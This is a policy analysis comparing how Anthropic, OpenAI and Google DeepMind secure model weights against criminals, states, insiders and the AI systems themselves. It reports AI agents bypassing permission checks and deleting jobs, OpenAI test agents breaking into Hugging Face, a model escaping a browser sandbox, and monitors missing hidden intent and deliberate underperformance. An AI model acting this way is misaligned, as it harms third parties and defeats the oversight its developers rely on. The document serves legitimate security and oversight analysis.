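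Another control limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. As an illustration, two terabytes of weights would take under six hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second but about 23 days at one megabyte per second, which would give defenders much longer to notice. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary. It hopes eventually to make them low enough that a thief who had broken through most other defenses would still struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught.

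The activation report describes the excluded attackers more broadly than the policy does. It excludes "nation-state attackers" and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", but keeps undifferentiated attacks by state-sponsored groups in scope. The policy excludes only about ten non-state actors, so the report could exclude a skilled criminal group that the policy covers.

### Whether a cloud provider's executive is an insider

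Anthropic runs its models partly in Amazon's and Google's data centers, so copies of the weights are on machines it doesn't own. When Anthropic announced in late 2025 that Microsoft would host its models too, an outside critic argued publicly that the company was probably violating its own policy.

The critic pointed out that the attackers in scope include corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at a cloud provider ordered such a team to take the weights, it could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, which often makes it possible to extract what is in their memory. The exclusion for about ten non-state actors would not apply, because the team would have no state backing and would not need zero-days. The critic thought there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three providers had a team capable of this, but only about a 6 percent chance that any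 of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic complained that Anthropic had promised to stop such a team and apparently couldn't.

Anthropic's deputy security chief replied, in effect, that the defenses were good enough, because ASL-3 protections extended to every environment where the models ran, including the cloud, with no exceptions. Another employee replied that the scenario was out of scope, meaning Anthropic had never promised to stop this attack, because the May 2025 footnote excluded sophisticated insiders. The deputy security chief later pointed to the footnote as well.

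The second answer depends on who counts as an insider, and either reading causes trouble for Anthropic. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights". If that includes anyone who can get to the machines, cloud executives are sophisticated insiders and out of scope. But Anthropic had justified the exclusion by the small number of people involved, and the critic estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy had assumed.

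If an insider is instead someone with authorized access to the weights, the number of insiders stays small. The second employee said this was the intended meaning, doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access, and did not know why the footnote referred to systems rather than weights. But under this definition, a cloud executive without authorized access to the weights is not an insider, so a team working for that executive is in scope again.

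The policy's wording supports the critic. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", an odd term for another company's staff. The policy also treats partners' data centers separately and requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the security criteria there. The activation report tells partners to have their own "insider threat protections", which shows that Anthropic had considered dishonest staff at partner companies, but not that it had excluded them from its promise.

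The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic was in breach. One defender of the cloud providers pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that people with unrestricted access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Anthropic had published a paper on the safeguards a data center would need against physical attack, and the critic believed that most of them were not yet standard practice.

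The second employee also argued that theft by a cloud provider would add little to the risk from models at this level, since the main concern was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. This is reasonable, and even the critic didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. But the argument is a reason to list cloud providers among the excluded attackers, where readers could see the exclusion. The employee agreed to push for a clarification in the next version.

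### Results for the five test attackers

The lists omit one test attacker, an AI system that copies itself out. In 2023, Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights. In its early sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic was more cautious and called for security that would make theft prohibitively expensive for a state, even with help from employees "and the model itself". Once a model can automate junior research, Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to explain how it has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals.

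| Test attacker | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 (2024 to early 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Covered; theft should be unlikely | In scope | In scope |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Covered by insider controls | In scope, under "most insider risk" | Out of scope |
| C. State service running mass phishing | Theft should be expensive | In scope | In scope |
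| D. State service targeting the company | Theft should be expensive | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| E. The developer's own AI system | Considered, but judged unlikely to succeed | Not listed | Not listed |

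## Anthropic's 2026 policy and the arguments about defending alone against states

Anthropic had left defense against targeted state attacks to ASL-4, but it never turned its 2023 outline of that standard into requirements. In March 2025 it also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

The pledge still had some force, because Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If a model crossed an ASL-4 threshold, the policy as written required the company to protect it against states or stop training or deploying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, ended that obligation. It has separate columns for Anthropic's own plan, which the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and for recommendations to the whole industry,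 which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Protection against states is now one of the recommendations.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the change that it had always expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that governments would see the danger in time and help. Instead, federal policy moved toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic's own tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for public action. The company could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

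Withdrawing the pledge openly was better than quietly weakening it, since outsiders would have struggled to tell that ASL-4 had been weakened. But Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build its ASL-3 safeguards, because staff had to treat them as requirements for launching a model. The new policy puts no such pressure on staff to work on the harder problem of stopping states.

### Which attackers each threshold names

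Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Attackers the industry should stop | Security recommended to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
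| Novel weapons: the model replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Roughly SL4, depending on who is outside a shared safety regime | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI systems themselves | Code review, restricted access and monitoring; no RAND level | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
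| Automated research and development | Teams backed by top-tier states, insiders with maximal access, and AI systems | Roughly SL4, with a similar qualification | Security research, central records and other measures; no guarantee |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for non-novel weapons, but its plans fall short for novel ones. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for such a model but plans only ASL-3 protections for its own, which don't cover targeted state operations. In 2025, it expected that a model that substantially helped a moderately resourced state weapons program would need ASL-4. The two thresholds are worded differently but concern similar dangers.

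A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Once a model crosses the threshold, the industry should have a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

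SL4 seems too low for that purpose, because RAND's level for stopping a state's top-priority operations is SL5. Anthropic expects automated research to be able to disrupt the global balance of power, so a rival government would have good reason to give top priority to stealing a model that can do this research. The word "roughly" leaves some room for stronger security, which a developer that took the required argument seriously might need.

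Anthropic also qualifies SL4, saying that developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime." If the United States and China agreed on safeguards and could check each other's compliance, an American company could worry less about Chinese theft, because Chinese developers would have to apply the same safeguards to a stolen model. The company could then plan its security around the strongest state outside the agreement. No such regime exists yet, so the qualification doesn't currently rule out any attackers. Even if one did, a government could sign the agreement but keep spying and run stolen weights in a program hidden from inspectors.

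The recommendations can bind Anthropic in limited circumstances. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to match their overall protection, delaying if necessary. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. Neither promise to delay covers a model past only the novel weapons threshold.

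### Moonshot research and the security Roadmap

Anthropic's plan for defending against top-tier states begins with research. The company promises to complete "moonshot" security projects, which it describes as ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers. The details are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

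The first moonshot goal, set in February 2026, was only to choose and start one to three projects by April 1. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the Roadmap, lists the candidates, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system to keep researchers from handling raw weights. Anthropic chose two other projects. One was a small mock-up of its main systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, to test how much this would slow research. The other was a method of signing a model's outputs to prove which weights had produced them. Signing could reveal that an intruder had altered a model, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from copying the weights.

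In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of the mock-up from May 15 to September 30 to focus on more ordinary security improvements. It said early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

By October 19, Anthropic said it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It also planned to run some inference systems, which operate finished models, in isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on physical security, which was part of the original goal. The signing prototype worked on production traffic, and signing had already caught one harmless error.

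Anthropic then marked the moonshot goal completed and removed it from the list. The main remaining security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is due on July 1, 2027. Anthropic aims to make a strong majority of a set of improvements to its internal systems, and in October it added goals for the physical security of data centers and for platform security. By January 1, 2027, it also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems will search for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders. Its summaries of the two goals don't mention states or a RAND level.

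The deadline for Anthropic's main security goal may also be too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so it might cross the threshold at which it recommends protection against top-tier states several months before that deadline.

### A new reason for excluding states

Anthropic now publishes an assessment of its models' dangers and its own safeguards every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. It keeps the ASL-3 exclusions from 2025, but for a different reason. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a state would gain little from a stolen ASL-3 model, but in February 2026 it wrote that stopping states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

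The new reasoning is more candid. Under it, Anthropic can exclude states until its security improves, even if a model becomes useful enough to them that the old reasoning would have ended the exclusion.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. A cybersecurity blog's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic again put state attackers with new zero-day chains out of scope and added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* broadly agrees that developers cannot currently stop such attackers.

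Anthropic expects the task to get harder because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and because it thinks AI is improving faster than defenses. Theft also becomes more attractive as developers check customers more carefully and make it harder to train a copy from a model's answers. The public report lists ten controls on access to the weights, but Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far its security falls short. Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer to see the full text only once a report covers a model past the automated research threshold, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

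That threshold may be getting closer. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating. Model 2, an internal model that the company doesn't intend to release, scored 62.8 percent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report. One test score is far from showing that the model could replace the whole research staff. But withholding Model 2 from customers doesn't stop a spy from copying it.

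### Whether a company can stop states without government help

Anthropic illustrates how hard the problem is by citing RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was out of reach. This is weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, a lower level. RAND warned in the same report that sufficient security might require investments "starting today" well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. Some measures may have been infeasible in 2026 because companies had not started investing in them in 2024.

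Governments' own record is better evidence for Anthropic's position. States regularly steal each other's classified information, so even the methods that protect military secrets might not keep out a determined intelligence service. A company also can't do some of what a government can, such as intercept a rival's communications or run security clearances.

One reply is that a developer could protect its research servers first. It has to run its public models in many data centers and keep them connected to customers, which gives an attacker many ways in, but it could keep its most capable internal models in fewer places with fewer connections. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also proposes starting with internal models. In an online discussion of whether any company could withstand state hackers, one commenter similarly argued for moving advanced AI research to protected servers. Another answered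 that this would halt frontier training at the company for months, if not years.

Anthropic built its mock-up partly to measure this cost, but its October update doesn't give a figure. The company has some experience with restricted networks because it provides versions of Claude for US national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users need a clearance and must work from accredited networks. Running a finished model there is much easier than training a new one, because a research team constantly changes its code and moves large amounts of data. Anthropic also sells a commercial version of the strongest model it offers on those clouds, so a thief could try to steal similar weights from somewhere less secure.

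The argument that a company cannot feasibly defend against states alone is therefore strong for models it sells around the world. For a few internal models, the obstacle looks more like a large and still unmeasured cost.

### Whether a careful company would fall behind

Anthropic's second argument, in version 3.0, is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

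This argument is stronger for American rivals than for foreign states that can steal the weights. Suppose that protection against states would delay Anthropic by six months and that Anthropic leads an American rival by three. Anthropic would lose that lead by building the protection. But if a foreign state can copy the weights as soon as training ends, Anthropic has no lead over that state to lose, and weak security lets the state's own developers catch up without paying for the research. A developer that stays ahead to keep dangerous models from a rival government therefore undermines its own purpose if that government can steal them.

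The stricter reply is that a company shouldn't build what it can't protect. Anthropic's earlier policy came close to this by requiring the company to stop if it lacked the specified safeguards. How much stopping helps depends on how far behind other companies are. If a less secure company built an equally capable model a few months later, a state could steal that one instead, so stopping would gain only those months. Stopping would keep the model from states for much longer if Anthropic were well ahead. Anthropic partly accepts this by promising to delay when it has a significant lead, but it decides for itself whether it has one.

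A company could also use the competition argument to avoid almost any expensive safeguard. The argument is stronger the more a measure slows development, so a figure from the mock-up would be very useful. Two-party approval for access to the weights slows people down a little, and Anthropic adopted it without waiting for competitors. Anthropic also says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place unilaterally at reasonable cost. Moving all research to an isolated network would be a much bigger sacrifice.

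### Whether defense against states is a government's job

One argument is that the government should defend frontier developers as it defends other national assets. Citizens don't expect a private company to fight off a foreign army, and an intelligence service is also an arm of a state. Anthropic doesn't go quite this far, but it calls effective government engagement necessary and achievable.

The comparison with an army fails because the developer controls the weights that the attacker wants. An intelligence agency can warn a company about a coming attack or threaten to retaliate, but only the company decides how many engineers can access the weights and which data centers hold copies. The company also profits from those decisions. If it chooses convenience over security, the government has to defend an easier target. Both are therefore responsible for part of the defense, and the disagreement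 is about what each may ask of the other.

One answer is for governments to share intelligence about attackers, vet staff and test defenses, and in return require companies to meet a standard and admit inspectors. Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. In June 2026, it also published a proposal for federal legislation, its Advanced AI Framework.

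Under such a bargain, a company that admits government staff to its systems makes it easier for its own government to take the weights or alter a model. A company might also accept the help and lobby against the duties. But help without duties would make taxpayers cover part of the cost of a risk that the company can keep increasing, which seems harder to defend than duties phased in as the help arrives.

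### Coverage of the five test attackers

Anthropic's plan for central records treats AI systems as possible insiders, which its ASL-3 attacker lists did not. The February Risk Report also assesses the danger that a model could copy itself out of Anthropic's systems and operate on its own. These measures help with attacker E, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* revealed serious gaps in monitoring. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

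| Test attacker | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Covered by ASL-3 protections | Covered from the non-novel weapons threshold |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Out of scope for ASL-3; central records should help detect it | Covered at the automated research threshold, even for the most privileged staff |
| C. State service running mass phishing | Not excluded; ordinary ASL-3 controls apply | Covered as opportunistic theft |
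| D. State service targeting the company | Out of scope for ASL-3; research and general security improvements | Roughly SL4 at the novel weapons and automated research thresholds, unless a shared safety regime binds the attacker |
| E. The developer's own AI system | Risk assessment and partial monitoring | A strong argument that the system won't cause a catastrophe; no RAND level |

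## OpenAI's High and Critical security standards

Anthropic lists which attackers its ASL-3 security should stop and which it need not. OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework describes the security controls OpenAI will use but has never listed the attackers they should stop. In April 2025, OpenAI also postponed writing the security standard for its most dangerous models. In August 2026, it concluded that a model called GPT-6 Astra might already have reached that level of danger, and it was still promising to revise the framework.

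### The 2023 clause on exfiltration

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy. It planned to score each model with and without its safeguards. The score with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model or keep developing it, while the other determined how well OpenAI had to guard it, which makes sense because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards.

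If a model scored high without safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company promised security designed to stop anyone from getting around its controls "via exfiltration". OpenAI didn't specify who might attempt this. It left its security team to assess what was needed and suggested measures such as limiting access to a named list of people and running the model only in restricted environments. The suggestions covered algorithmic secrets as well as weights, so the clause was broader than the White House commitment OpenAI had signed five months earlier.

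OpenAI did mention state-linked groups in the beta, but as possible users of its models. Its example was Russian disinformation groups using a model to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

It also covered the risk that a model might steal itself. A model counted as critical if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", and OpenAI could then continue only work that improved safety until it had reduced the risk. Because this part of the threshold depended on OpenAI's own defenses, a model could drop back below it if the company improved its security.

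### What the High standard requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version in April 2025. It covers three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and it has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises to use "appropriate security controls" while it develops such a model and describes them in an appendix.

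| Area of security | Main practices for High models |
|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Map internal and external threats and the ways they could reach a model |
| Layered defense | Data center security, separate network segments, isolated workloads, encryption |
| Access | Permissions limited by job, multi-factor authentication, managed devices, logs |
| Development and suppliers | Code analysis, several people's approval for changes to critical infrastructure, supplier checks |
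| Operations | Round-the-clock monitoring, patching, simulated attacks |
| Auditing | Regular outside audits, with summaries for the public |

OpenAI doesn't make it entirely clear how binding the list is. It introduces the whole appendix as illustrative, but in the part on security it writes that it "will require the following practices". The more specific wording presumably takes precedence.

The controls should protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers every possible human attacker. OpenAI doesn't exclude states, or employees with access to the weights, whom Anthropic excluded in a footnote a month later. OpenAI's stated coverage is therefore wider than Anthropic's, but OpenAI doesn't commit to making theft unlikely or expensive for any particular attacker. For example, separate network segments could mean a firewall between two departments or a set of machines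 with no outside connection, and only the second would seriously slow down an intelligence service.

The outside standards that OpenAI cites don't establish which attackers it must defend against. Ordinary technology companies use ISO 27001 and SOC 2 to reassure customers, and RAND judged that standard industry practice could not keep out a determined and capable state. OpenAI also cites NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of controls for US federal systems, and FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. Both have more and less demanding versions, and OpenAI doesn't specify which it follows.

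OpenAI probably has a list of attackers, because it requires its staff to model threats systematically. It hasn't published those threat models, so outsiders can't tell whether it excludes the same state operations as Anthropic. Anthropic's exclusions attract criticism partly because they are public.

OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause is mainly about releases, but elsewhere OpenAI counts security controls as "safeguards", so the clause might also apply to protection against theft.

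In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document is more specific about unreleased weights, which OpenAI encrypts in storage and in transit and protects with multi-party approval. It still doesn't name states as attackers. It lists the same security measures for all its risk tiers, even though the highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

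Under "Insider threats", OpenAI lists staff screening, monitoring for unusual activity, running models in sandboxes (closed environments that limit what software can reach), and restricting outgoing connections by default. OpenAI may have included sandboxes because it already thought of its models as a kind of insider, or only because sandboxes make it harder for a dishonest employee to use a model to smuggle out data.

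### The standard OpenAI left for later

A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it or if it acts on its own, and OpenAI listed its own infrastructure among the systems a Critical model might hack. OpenAI wrote that its approach would have to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external", and misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

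OpenAI did not define the Critical security standard. It said it would "halt further development" until it had specified the necessary safeguards and security controls, and it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical.

This is a good default in one respect, because work stops if nobody has written the standard. But OpenAI decides what the standard contains, and if it has to decide while an expensive and commercially valuable model is on hold, it may be tempted to set a weak one. Anthropic recognized a similar temptation when it said it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet. The best argument for waiting to write the standard is that OpenAI would know more about the model by then. In 2026, it did learn something important from an attack by models it hadn't rated Critical.

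### How OpenAI's own agents became attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". Possible safeguards include limits on internet access, passwords and permissions, and monitoring of what agents do. A test may not count as a deployment, although one with a great many agents might.

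OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. It concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later said, based on tests run after the attack, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI had adequate defenses but hadn't applied them to its own research. However, the evidence comes only from OpenAI, and it is easier to design a test for an attack that has already happened.

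OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then changed its rules in several ways:

- Code written by a model must run in stronger isolation, as must any software that a model's output could compromise.
- New network controls should ensure that breaking into one workload or service doesn't by itself open a way to the internet or other internal networks.
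- OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol.
- If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI monitors some work as a precaution against what its own software might do. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the work uses, which is a substantial expense.

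The new rules also change whom security is meant to protect. RAND's scale and most of the policies that cite it treat the developer as the victim of an attack. In the Hugging Face incident, the attack came from inside OpenAI and the victim was another company. Test attacker E in this comparison differs slightly from the agent in that incident, because E copies its own weights out. Isolation helps against both, but limiting how fast data can leave is much less useful against an agent that attacks outsiders, because it can break into another company over a slow connection.

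### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule on Astra

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra. The company announced isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection and encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

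On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first OpenAI had placed at that level. One piece of evidence was a test in which Astra had to attack a widely used browser while experts supervised it but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break out of the sandbox in a version of the browser that lacked some normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

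After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28, four days before it called Astra Critical.

Whether this broke the promise to halt depends on what counts as having "specified" a standard. OpenAI can argue that it listed new controls as soon as it suspected the model was Critical, and that it allowed only work that met them. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to publish the full standard. But on August 18 OpenAI described requirements that it had only started to implement, and it promised to revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together. The September 1 announcement of Astra's status doesn't mention a revised version or set a general test for whether the weights of a Critical model are secure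 enough.

OpenAI seems to have taken the purpose of the rule seriously, since it delayed valuable work. Outsiders still can't check whether it met the Critical security standard, because it has not presented such a standard in its announcements about Astra. The public requirements are a list of measures for one model, and OpenAI could choose a different list for the next.

### Theft is missing from the two main dangers

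OpenAI's announcement describes two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm. People might use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorized. The announcement does not list theft of the weights as a third way, although OpenAI does protect against it with encryption and tighter access for Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model), restrictions on outgoing data, tools to detect the exfiltration of weights, and a program on insider risk. OpenAI does not relate these measures to any level of attacker.

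This omission is strange because theft would defeat most of the protection against malicious users. OpenAI's filters and account bans would not apply to a stolen copy, and a competent thief could probably retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The system card mentions states only as possible users of the model. OpenAI includes "state programs" among those who might misuse it to make biological weapons. For cyberattacks, OpenAI considers "well-resourced actors and smaller operations", and it is taking steps to restrict access from high-risk jurisdictions. OpenAI's internal safeguards report, which contains details it considers unsuitable for publication, might discuss theft by states.

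Astra also weakens Anthropic's 2024 argument for leaving out state attackers, which was that states would gain little from a stolen model. States already have zero-days, but OpenAI describes new ones as scarce. A Critical model can produce them without human help, so even a well-equipped intelligence service would probably want one.

The same ability narrows the gap between what criminals and states can do. A gang with a model like Astra could have a ready stock of zero-days close to a state's, so a developer that promises to stop only criminals might need some of the defenses it had reserved for state attackers.

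### Whether the new controls would contain Astra

OpenAI has published more detailed evidence on containing the model itself than on stopping human thieves. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and that Astra never did. A week later, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

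Astra is also better than Sol at breaking out if it tries. In another test, OpenAI gave the models 22 targets modeled on its internal software, including some of the programs that control outgoing connections. Astra broke through 10 targets, while Sol broke through one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs alone, because they are surrounded by containers, operating systems and virtual machines. That is a fair answer, but Astra also took full control of a well-protected operating system in a separate test. Irregular, an outside security lab that tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

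Monitoring is another, imperfect layer of defense. When OpenAI told Astra to hide its intentions, monitors that could see only its reasoning sometimes missed what it was doing. Monitors that could also see its actions caught every attack on the tempting targets, but they were much less reliable at detecting when Astra deliberately underperformed. Such underperformance could distort the test results that OpenAI partly relies on to decide how tightly it must contain a model.

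### Coverage of the five test attackers

| Test attacker | Beta framework, 2023 | High standard, 2025 | Requirements for Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Covered as exfiltration by anyone | Covered as an external adversary | Covered by general security controls |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Covered through access limits | Covered as an internal adversary, with no exemption for privileged staff | Covered by the insider program and tighter access to checkpoints |
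| C. State service running mass phishing | Not excluded | Not excluded; an external adversary | Not excluded; general controls apply |
| D. State service targeting the company | Neither named nor excluded | Neither named nor excluded; no stated level of protection | Same, with stronger protection of the weights |
| E. The developer's own AI system | Critical if it could copy itself out | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of High cyber models | Covered by isolation and monitoring, though OpenAI doesn't single out theft of its own weights |

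## Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, defines attackers using RAND's scale, whereas OpenAI leaves them undefined. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and recommends a RAND security level for each. RAND's report describes how strong a thief each security level should stop. But Google addresses these recommendations to the whole industry, and it can fall short of them without breaking its own framework.

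### Four versions in two years

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, used the company's own five security levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. Level 1 limited access to the most valuable models and was roughly equivalent to RAND's third level. At level 4, roughly equivalent to RAND's fifth, people generally could not access the weights, even with a colleague's approval.

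Google hadn't yet decided which dangerous abilities called for which level. It promised that if a model came close to a threshold before the right security was ready, Google would pause development or take other steps to keep the model from crossing it unprotected.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, adopted RAND's security levels and assigned one to each threshold. Most thresholds got SL2, which seems to be lower than the first step up on the old scale. The comparison is rough because Google had based the old scale's RAND equivalents on an earlier RAND working paper. The new mapping stopped at SL4, so it had no equivalent of the old top level. Google also softened its promise, writing only that its response to a dangerous model "may involve" a hold.

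Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September, dropped the sentence about holds and listed conditions under which Google would accept a model's risk. The current version, 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), replaced it on April 17, 2026, and raised the recommended security level for several thresholds from SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+". An outside review by frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the higher level and noted that this was the only version Google had published without a press release.

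| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Attackers the current level implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons: the model helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Cyber: the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ | Same |
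| Manipulation: the model can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | No threshold | SL2 | SL2+ | Same |
| AI research, acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) |
| AI research, automation: the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including states (OC4) |

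Google reworded most of these thresholds between versions. Version 2.0 had a second cyber threshold, for cheap automated attacks on poorly defended organizations, and recommended SL2 for it too.

### What the plus sign adds

SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional hacker. For 14 months, Google recommended it as the minimum for a model that could help people cause severe harm with biological weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which has a similar weapons threshold, covered organized criminals throughout that period. SL2 also leaves out insiders, such as a dishonest engineer. Google's actual security may well have been better, since the company writes that it may commonly exceed these minimums.

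SL2+ fills much of the gap, as Google DeepMind defines it as SL2 with extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Examples include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks, checking training data for signs of tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. They also include a simulated attack in the style of an advanced persistent threat, which is usually state-backed, but Google does not list such threats among the attackers SL2+ is meant to address.

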